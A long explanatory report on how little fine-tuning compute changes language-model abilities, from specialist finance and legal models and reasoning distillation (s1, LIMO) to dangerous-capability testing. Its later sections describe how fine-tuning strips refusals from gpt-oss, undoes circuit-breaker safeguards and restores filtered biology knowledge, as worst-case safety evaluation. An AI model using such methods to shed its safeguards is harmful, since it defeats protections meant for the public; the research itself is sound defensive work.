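Bloomberg, the financial data company, took the most expensive route. It trained a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch rather than adapting an existing one, as *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes. The company had collected financial documents for forty years. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that the training data contained 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text.

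One pass over the whole collection would take about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but Bloomberg used only part of it. Even so, the training compute was of the same order as GPT-3's and up to 25 times what Google used for the extra training of Minerva 8B. The specialist training was the pretraining, so there is no separate compute share to report.

*Large Language Models in Finance* (2023) reports that BloombergGPT averaged 62.51 on financial tests, compared with 54.35 for BLOOM, an open general model more than three times its size, with 176 billion parameters. But some of the tests were Bloomberg's own, and BLOOM was a weak baseline by the time Bloomberg published its paper, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4.

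Bloomberg released neither BloombergGPT nor its data, so nobody outside the company can run a controlled comparison with GPT-4. The model's 8-point lead over BLOOM therefore doesn't show that it beat the best general model of 2023. *FinGPT* (2023) also points out that financial knowledge goes out of date quickly and that retraining a model like BloombergGPT is expensive. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can start again from a better one each year.

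In law, *SaulLM-7B* (2024) describes continued pretraining of Mistral-7B on legal text, with some instructions mixed in. Before any separate instruction stage, the model scored 0.38 on LegalBench-Instruct, a collection of legal tasks, about the same as the 0.39 of Llama-2-7B-chat, which had been through one. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions alone, the legal model significantly outperformed Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, and adding legal instructions raised its score again. These results suggest that the legal text itself helped, though the two developers may also have used different general instructions.

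*SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024), from the same project, reports that two larger legal models built on Mixtral beat Llama 3, the original Mixtral models and GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old, on these tasks. They followed general instructions slightly less well than Llama 3 and Mixtral's own tuned version, which the developers attribute to the difficulty of matching Meta's and Mistral's later training. This is better evidence for specialist models than most of the medical comparisons, but Jeong and colleagues' results show how much such a margin can depend on which model the prompts were chosen to suit.

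### Teaching a model new facts

A hospital or law firm may want to fine-tune a model to teach it facts it lacks. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how well that works, using short factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. They first asked the base model each question repeatedly, with different examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how reliably the model answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

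The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) notes that training on facts the model was already likely to get right, by contrast, improved its test accuracy and preserved what it knew. For this kind of knowledge, fine-tuning was better at drawing out what the model already knew than at teaching it new facts.

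*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings about why fine-tuning on new facts can lead to hallucinations. When a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, it tends to imitate the answers it learned for unfamiliar training questions. Newly learned names also become more probable in contexts where they don't belong. For instance, a model trained on the fact that an obscure engineer was born in Graz may start to give Graz as the birthplace of other people. The paper also notes that earlier experiments mostly used short questions and mixed known with unknown facts, so the size of the effect may differ in other tasks.

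*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) links hallucination to forgetting and proposes a law for it. If forgetting is the main cause, replaying earlier training data should reduce hallucination.

Fine-tuning can still add facts, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed in an experiment with recent news events. Continued pretraining may work better than training on question-and-answer pairs, because a large collection of text repeats a fact in many settings. But for facts that change often or must be exactly right, it is usually safer to look up the relevant document and put it in the prompt.

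### Where specialists still have an advantage

Specialist models can be worth using even if they don't beat the best general model. Jeong and colleagues say that high prices, secrecy about how the models work and concerns about patient privacy make it harder for hospitals to use commercial models. A hospital can run a small open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an outside company.

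Small models are also cheaper to run. A model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly a seventeenth of the arithmetic per token that one with 70 billion needs. A small model can therefore be the better choice for a frequent task if it does that task well enough, and fine-tuning often makes it good enough. Private data is another reason to train a specialist model. Bloomberg's model could turn plain-English requests into the company's own query language, which general models would have had little chance to learn from public text.

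Specialist models should also keep their lead longer in fields where most of the data isn't in words. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small model trained on protein sequences and information about their evolution and function. Larger models trained on more of this data did predictably better on computer tests, though OpenAI cautions that such tests often poorly predict usefulness in the laboratory.

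In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. It scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%, according to a summary on prg-sh.pages.dev. This 1.9-point lead is small compared with the Minerva results.

Protein design now offers a more direct test. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target.

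The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialist design model published in 2023, reported 19%. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. GPT-6.2 also worked with specialist models, so the 10.9% is a combined result and doesn't show what GPT-6.2 would achieve alone.

The task in a second round was to write new sequences for existing structures. Of 182 redesigned sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 (70%) attached to their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still attached to theirs.

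On MotifBench, a computer test in which models design proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2's structures scored slightly below RFdiffusion's. Of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model, 43.7% met the test's requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. If laboratory tests confirm that result, a general model will have overtaken this specialist after about three years, several times as long as either lead on MedQA lasted.

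## Reasoning from about a thousand worked solutions (2025-2026)

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1-preview, the general model that overtook specialist medical models on MedQA. In early 2025 two research groups beat o1-preview at competition mathematics by fine-tuning an open model on about a thousand worked solutions, in one case for 26 minutes. Their scores are out of date now that the best models have saturated AIME, but the experiments still matter because they used so little training.

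### How the s1 team chose its examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions. A Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, wrote a solution to each one, including the long train of thought before the answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace. The team then reduced the set in three stages:

1. **Quality.** They dropped questions on which Google's service had failed and questions with formatting faults, which left 51,581.
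2. **Difficulty.** They dropped every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could already solve. This left 24,496.
3. **Diversity.** Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions by subject. A program then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favouring long traces, until it had 1,000.

The final set covers 50 subjects and contains 4.7 million tokens. The team took 384 of the examples directly from sources it trusted. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions correct, but the team kept the wrong ones because it wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

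The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already pretrained and tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

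GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions. Budget forcing is a way of running the model that involves no training. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the token that would end the trace and adds "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes finds a mistake. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added two more.

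The pool of 59,029 questions included MATH problems, AIME problems from 1983 to 2021 and other questions from GPQA. The team removed overlaps with the test questions, but the model may still have trained on questions similar to those in all three tests.

To check the selection of examples, the team fine-tuned the same model on other sets. A thousand examples picked at random gave 36.7% on AIME and 90.6% on MATH-500, while a thousand picked only for diversity gave 26.7% and 91.2%. The thousand longest traces did slightly better than s1's set on GPQA, at 59.6%, and worse on MATH-500, at 90.4%. On AIME, the 95% confidence interval for their shortfall against s1's set was 0 to 37 points. Training on all 59,029 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave 53.3% on AIME and 92.8% on MATH-500.

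Random selection therefore produced 6.6 of the 9 points that s1's set added on MATH-500, so most of that gain came from training on a thousand long traces, however they were chosen. Careful selection seems to matter more on AIME, although the difference between 36.7% with random selection and 50.0% with s1's set is only four problems. The model trained on the full set solved one more problem than the model trained on the selected thousand, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The experiment is therefore too small to show that the 58,000 additional examples add nothing.

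### LIMO

LIMO stands for "less is more for reasoning" and is named after LIMA. The first version, in February 2025, used 817 examples. In July the team replaced both the examples and the model, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the revised set in *LIMO* from tens of millions of mathematics problems. They discarded any that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger reasoning model then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept the 2,125 that it solved one to three times.

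Three reasoning models wrote solutions to these problems: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The team scored each solution on a weighted sum of its length (30%) and its use of words such as "check" and "verify" (20%), tentative words such as "perhaps" (25%), and connectives such as "therefore" (25%). They kept the best solution to each problem, then selected the 800 best problem-solution pairs.

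The base model was again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After 15 passes over the 800 examples, its score rose from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH-500. Muennighoff and colleagues list scores of 56.3% and 94.8% for the first version, which used 817 examples.

For the same base model, Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% on AIME 2024 from a single attempt per problem, while Ye and colleagues measured 16.5% averaged over four attempts. That difference of three problems alone makes LIMO's gain look ten points larger than it would from the higher baseline. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that scores could change between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long trace can lead to a different answer.

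LIMO's abstract reports an absolute improvement of 45.8% across varied tests, which is the gap between LIMO's average of 78.1% and the 32.3% average of a model that the team fine-tuned on 100,000 other examples. The untuned base model averaged 49.9%, so LIMO improved on it by 28.2 points.

### The compute share and what it leaves out

The s1 team made five passes over 4.7 million tokens, or 23.5 million tokens in total. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion, which gives

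compute share = 23.5 million ÷ 18 trillion ≈ 0.00013%

The share for s1 is about a sixth of LIMA's. The s1 model was fine-tuned on twice as many tokens as LIMA, but its base model had seen 13 times as many in pretraining. No LIMO solution exceeded 16,384 tokens, so 15 passes over 800 solutions come to at most 197 million tokens, a share of at most 0.0011%.

Neither figure includes the compute used by the teacher models. Gemini wrote traces for all 59,029 questions, averaging 3,600 tokens of thinking each, or about 212 million tokens in total. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it. If Gemini used as many parameters per token as the student, writing the traces took three times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

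LIMO's search probably took even more compute. If it began with 10 million problems and the small mathematics model wrote just one 500-token answer to each, writing those answers would have taken about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly twice the most that LIMO's fine-tuning could have used.

Some of the skill came from the teacher model, which had taken far more compute to train. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write new solutions to the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training. Without budget forcing, the new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, up from 50.0% for s1, and 50.0% on AIME 2025, up from 26.7%. The questions and training procedure were the same, so the better teacher accounts for the rise. DeepSeek had built R1 with reinforcement learning on millions of samples.

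The base model's mathematical ability mattered more than anything else the teams varied. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older Alibaba model with the same architecture, on the same 800 examples. It reached 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH-500, 54 and 30 points below LIMO. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code, although the two models also differ in other ways.

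If mathematics made up 3% of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, about the same share as in OLMo 2's, the model was trained on 540 billion tokens of mathematics. That is 23,000 times as many tokens as the s1 team used for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also makes answers longer, so each one takes more compute. On AIME, s1 generated about 7,000 tokens of thinking per problem. Because generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, 10,000 such answers take about as much compute as the whole fine-tuning run.

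| Compute counted for s1 | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.00013% |
| Fine-tuning and all traces, with a teacher as large as the student | 0.0005% |
| Fine-tuning and all traces, with a teacher ten times as large | 0.004% |
| One million answers of 7,000 tokens | 0.013% |
| Mathematics in pretraining, at 3% of the text | 3% |

Counting the compute the teacher used to write the solutions multiplies the share several times, but the share remains tiny. Someone who already has Qwen2.5 and access to a reasoning model can obtain the improvement with very little compute. But nearly all the compute needed to produce a model that reasons well goes into the base model and the teacher, so the 0.00013% figure doesn't describe the total required.

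Longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question from the untuned model and chose among them by vote, but it still scored below s1. In another trial, they limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut off the ending of 74% of them. Because few of its training traces reached an answer, the resulting model generated nearly 21,000 thinking tokens per AIME problem, three times as many as s1, and solved only 30.0%.

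The gain also doesn't convert well into pretraining compute. Muennighoff and colleagues note that their 32-billion-parameter base model generally matches or beats Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter one on mathematics. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the compute-equivalent gain is above 2.25. But a line through the two untuned models would be flat or slope downwards, so, as with Codex, it would never reach the tuned model's score.

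### Whether less is more

Ye and colleagues varied the number of examples, always taking those with the highest quality scores:

| Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| 400 | 57.5% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| 1,200 | 64.2% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 69.6% | 95.8% |

The first 400 examples brought most of the gain, which supports the claim that a few examples are enough to start with. Ye and colleagues describe the later gains as diminishing returns. But training on 2,000 examples beat training on 800 by 6.3 points on AIME, even though their formula had ranked the additional examples lower. Scores on MATH-500 were already near the ceiling, so they had little room to improve.

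LIMO's comparisons with much larger sets are weaker evidence. The model trained on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems, did worse than the base model. But those examples contain ordinary step-by-step solutions, while LIMO's contain long traces, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their type.

The other comparison used OpenThoughts-114K, a set of 114,000 examples with traces by DeepSeek-R1. The model the LIMO team trained on it scored 80.6% on MATH-500, barely above the base model's 79.4%. This looks too low, because Muennighoff and colleagues list a score of 93.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Bespoke-Stratos, the set of 17,000 examples that OpenThoughts-114K grew out of. The LIMO team's training settings may not have suited the larger set.

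The developers of OpenThoughts reached a different conclusion about quantity. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, report scores for successive 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

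The last set is only slightly larger than the one before it, but better questions and a different teacher raised the AIME 2025 score by 14.6 points. The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the LIMO and s1.1 examples, and found that OpenThoughts3 did better across the range of dataset sizes it tested.

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples, to find out which choices mattered. Having the teacher answer each question up to 16 times enlarged the set and raised scores considerably. Selecting questions by difficulty or by the length of the answer also helped, as it had for s1. Questions from the best one or two sources gave better results than questions from eight or sixteen. Removing wrong answers brought no significant gain, which is consistent with s1's success using a set in which only half the answers were correct. QwQ-32B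 was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B itself scored lower on the tests.

Fine-tuning on a large set also takes little compute relative to pretraining. If the 1.2 million examples average 10,000 tokens, one pass over them takes 12 billion tokens, or 0.07% of an 18-trillion-token pretraining run. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 50.0% for s1.1, which has 32 billion parameters. The difference is one problem, so the two are about equal, but the smaller model needs less than a quarter of the arithmetic per token to run.

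Additional training data helps less at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of that size on 800,000 of R1's outputs, and it scored 49.6% on AIME 2025, no better than s1.1, which was trained on 1,000. For AIME 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues list the DeepSeek model at 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in another, against 56.7% for s1.1, so the size of its lead depends on who ran the test. Guha and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts2 beat DeepSeek's by 6% on AIME 2025. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best on larger models.

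### Weaker base models

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on the 800 examples. Scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 2.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 68.3% for the 72-billion-parameter model, with the 32-billion-parameter model at 63.3%. *LIMO* attributes the success of small sets to a base model that already contains the knowledge and examples that show at length how to use it. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the same examples, so its low score was presumably due to the base model.

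*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from a different developer, on LIMO's data. Most of the resulting AIME scores were below 10%. LIMO's examples worked better than a lower-quality set, but by a smaller margin for the 8B model than for the 3B model.

Small models may also learn the wrong thing from long traces. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), stronger models learned general procedures, such as going back after a mistake, even from solutions to a toy arithmetic game, while weaker models only became more long-winded. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies: mixing in shorter solutions, or using a medium-sized model as the teacher. OpenThoughts suggests a third remedy, using far more examples.

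### Whether the base model had seen the tests

Both teams removed training examples that shared runs of words with the test questions. This reduces the risk that the thousand examples contain test questions, but the base model's pretraining data is secret and could still contain them.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest exactly for about 55% of the problems, compared with about 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed none of the problems they gave it that were published after its release. It had evidently seen much of MATH-500 in training, and the base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, may have as well, since it belongs to the same family. Gains on MATH-500 by Qwen2.5 models are therefore poor evidence of better reasoning.

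AIME gives a partial check, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 after the 2024 contest and before the 2025 one. Muennighoff and colleagues list these scores:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| LIMO, first version | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| s1.1 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 56.3% | 42.1% |

Memorized problems are probably not the main cause of s1's drop, although it looks suspicious. The model s1.1 has the same base, and its score fell by only two problems. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini, which isn't based on Qwen, fell by 14 points, so the later contest may have been harder. Each contest has only 30 problems, so chance can also explain much of any difference.

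Ye and colleagues built further tests from recent Chinese exams to reduce the risk of contamination. On problems from China's 2024 high-school mathematics league, the score rose from 27.3% to 84.2%, about as much as on AIME. Contamination may have inflated some published scores, but it is unlikely to explain a gain that also appears on new problems in another language.

### Whether the examples taught or elicited

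Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposed the base model to large amounts of reasoning and that a thousand examples only activate the ability, an explanation similar to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

One of LIMO's side experiments supports them. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on different sets of 500 problems, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Training on problems from past AIME contests gave a score of 51.5% on AIME 2024, a 16% improvement from the choice of problems alone. If that means 16 points over the easiest set, which came from the two lowest levels of MATH, the easy problems still produced about 35%, twice the untuned score. The base model could almost certainly solve most of them already, so it presumably learned from them to think for longer and check its work.

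The survey by Yu and colleagues cites a more extreme case, in which fine-tuning on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Other studies in the survey suggest that fine-tuning can also add new abilities. Some found that it increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and one found that models trained on worked solutions could combine simple skills to solve more complex problems. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a million good examples might teach a model new mathematics even if ten corrupted ones can hardly do so.

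Reinforcement learning on a single problem has produced similar jumps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way and raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. One problem contains almost no mathematics to learn, so this is strong evidence that the training elicited ability the model already had. The size of the jump is hard to interpret, though, because Qwen models had probably been exposed to MATH-500.

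Li and colleagues found that reasoning models and ordinary ones disagreed on about 40% of word choices at the first word of a sentence, but on 15% a few words later. They then had a strong reasoning model write the opening words of sentences and a weaker model finish them. The pair kept 86% to 100% of the strong model's performance on four tests while using 30% to 50% less compute. Much of the benefit of long reasoning therefore seems to come from deciding what to do next, such as checking a result or trying another approach. Those decisions take few words, which may be why a few hundred examples can teach them to a model that already knows the mathematics.

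### Choosing examples from their first words

Difficulty filters are expensive because a strong model must write or judge a complete solution to every candidate question. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, select examples from the beginning of each trace:

1. They add random noise to the base model's parameters until its loss on the traces is two to three times as high. They then measure the loss on the first 100 tokens of each trace, where the writer usually restates the problem and plans an approach. Examples with a high loss count as hard, and the rest are dropped.
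2. They shift the parameters several steps in the direction in which fine-tuning would move them and record the loss on the first 1,000 tokens at each step. Two examples with similar losses throughout would change the model in similar ways, so the method picks examples from different groups.

In tests on medical and mathematical reasoning with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat earlier ones by up to 1.7% and was 91% more token-efficient. The accuracy gain is small, and the token saving is more useful. For s1's pool, a teacher that wrote 1,000 tokens per question and finished only the chosen thousand solutions would produce about 63 million tokens instead of 212 million. Finding the direction in the second step requires a fine-tuned copy of the model, which offsets some of the saving.

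Yu and colleagues conclude from their survey of the literature that the structure and quality of reasoning examples matter more than their number. They also warn that many such conclusions are only correlations. Long traces, for example, tend to come from harder problems and different teachers, and give the student more tokens to train on. One study in the survey found that accuracy first rises with the length of the training solutions and then falls. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. If so, LIMO's formula, which rewards length without limit, would suit some base models better than others.

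### How far the gain reaches

Fine-tuning on either small set improved science scores. LIMO's score on GPQA rose from 48.0% to 70.7%, although its training examples were all mathematics problems. The s1 set included science questions, but s1 gained less, rising from 49.0% to 56.6%.

The gain doesn't extend to every kind of reasoning. *SUPERNOVA* (Suvarna, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two reasoning models, OpenThinker-7B and OpenReasoner-7B, improved on their base models by more than 50% on hard mathematics tests such as AIME 2024. But they scored up to 8% lower than those base models on BBEH, a collection of 23 difficult tasks on topics such as cause and effect or the order of events.

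Some reported failures to generalise may come from stopping training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance outside the training subject first falls, then recovers as training continues and eventually exceeds its starting point. A team that tested its model during the dip would conclude that training had only narrowed its abilities. Yu and colleagues cite another study in which performance rose early and then declined, and suggest that the difference may lie in the tasks. Solution quality also mattered. Long traces with verified answers consistently improved performance in other subjects, while low-quality solutions did broad harm.

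The same experiments found a cost that mathematics scores don't show. As the models' reasoning improved, their safety got worse.

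## Cheap fine-tuning in dangerous-capability tests and in law (2023-2026)

Before releasing a leading model, developers usually test whether it could help someone create a biological weapon or break into computer systems. These tests measure the model before any further training. In the s1 paper, fine-tuning on a thousand examples nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics contest, and someone could try to raise a dangerous ability with similarly little training. A test of the released model therefore gives only a lower bound on what it could do after a little more training. Laws that regulate models by their training compute have a related problem, because a change that uses almost no compute can matter more than one that uses a lot.

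### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues concluded from this in 2023 that developers should test a model with the best fine-tuning, tools and prompts available, and then leave a margin for improvements that nobody has found yet. With this margin, which they call a safety buffer, protective measures such as restricted access begin before the model reaches the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's policy of that year, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as reached once the model passed half of the tasks. The 10% bar makes sense because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and fine-tuning can make rare successes more common.

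Deciding how wide the margin should be is harder. Suppose that scores on a test of dangerous ability rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Later fine-tuning with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would add 7 points, and a gain of 67 would add 18. Minerva's training had an estimated gain of 5 on one test and 67 on another. The same training can therefore require very different margins, and a developer has to choose one before knowing which abilities other people will try to improve.

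A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can use a narrower margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest monitoring what users send and receive, and restricting features or access when a risky enhancement appears. The developer can't do this if it publishes the model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that an assessment of an open-weight release should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. OpenAI tried to measure the margin rather than guess at it.

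In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss, mainly with reinforcement learning, to score as high as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for compute, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original gpt-oss, with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and with o3, an OpenAI model that had not reached the High capability level.

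In biology, fine-tuning raised scores substantially on many tests. On one set of questions requiring long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the experts' estimated baseline. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending such refusals and giving the model a web browser, but Wallace and colleagues attribute part of it to greater biological ability.

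Even so, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests, by one point. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved little. Scores on the hardest contest problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It had also already been trained extensively to use tools over many steps. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Similarly, fine-tuning Minerva on MATH's training problems had added nothing.

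Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little, if anything, to the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so the comparison is uneven. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that equal preparation can close most of a gap between models, so gpt-oss probably looks further ahead of its rivals than it was. That error is on the cautious side, but the estimate of the model's absolute ability may be too low, because the training sets were small and other people might find better methods. The team also thinks further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more.

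Wallace and colleagues point out that if each new model is compared only with existing ones, a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of capability through steps that each look small.

### Leaving the data out

Developers can also remove one field's data from training and measure how much ability the model loses. If a little fine-tuning then restores the ability, the model probably still had most of it, but if a lot of fine-tuning fails to restore it, the model probably lacked it.

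OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose pretraining included the full datasets. After both models received the same training to stop refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The team sees this as a hint that an attacker would gain little from further pretraining on biology. The evidence is weak because the two models may differ in other ways and halving a dataset usually changes a model's ability only slightly.

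O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed far more. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on complete data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter dropped documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in mid-training. A looser version used a small classifier to check the flagged mid-training documents and removed only 5.0% of documents at that stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

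The team measured the effect without dangerous material by using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested its own models without showing them the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in that second format, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

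The team then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the missing subjects. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout the 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. This fine-tuning took 0.055% of training compute, more than 400 times the share that s1 needed for its improvement in mathematics.

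Some of the unfiltered models had a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned these models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the ability that circuit breaking had targeted quickly returned. The articles could not have taught that ability, so circuit breaking had only suppressed it and the fine-tuning elicited it. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not change what they knew about the subject.

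Filtering removed knowledge from the models but not the ability to use it, so they still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Supplying passages may add little risk where people can easily find them, because they could read them without the model.

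The team also had another model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixed them into mid-training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, although the rewritten documents contained fewer correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these documents familiarized the models with biological language, which helped them guess on the test. Even on a dangerous-capability test, part of a rise in score can therefore come from practice for the test.

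Filtering may also work only for some kinds of harm. Earlier, other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the models were sometimes less robust than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without precise knowledge, but can learn scientific facts only from the few documents that contain them. This resembles the split between knowledge and style in the superficial alignment hypothesis.

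A share of 0.055% is still small, and the team expects that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can run thousands more. They may run out of suitable text before they run out of compute. Reaching the 21% share of Minerva's smallest model would take about 115 billion tokens, or more than 750 passes over the same documents. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, even though they contain only fairly harmless material. The filtered models were also small and weak for their time, and a better fine-tuning method might have restored the ability sooner.

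### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI made a similar comparison with a far larger model. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving much more post-training to Kimi K3, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. The additional training also made the model better at hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

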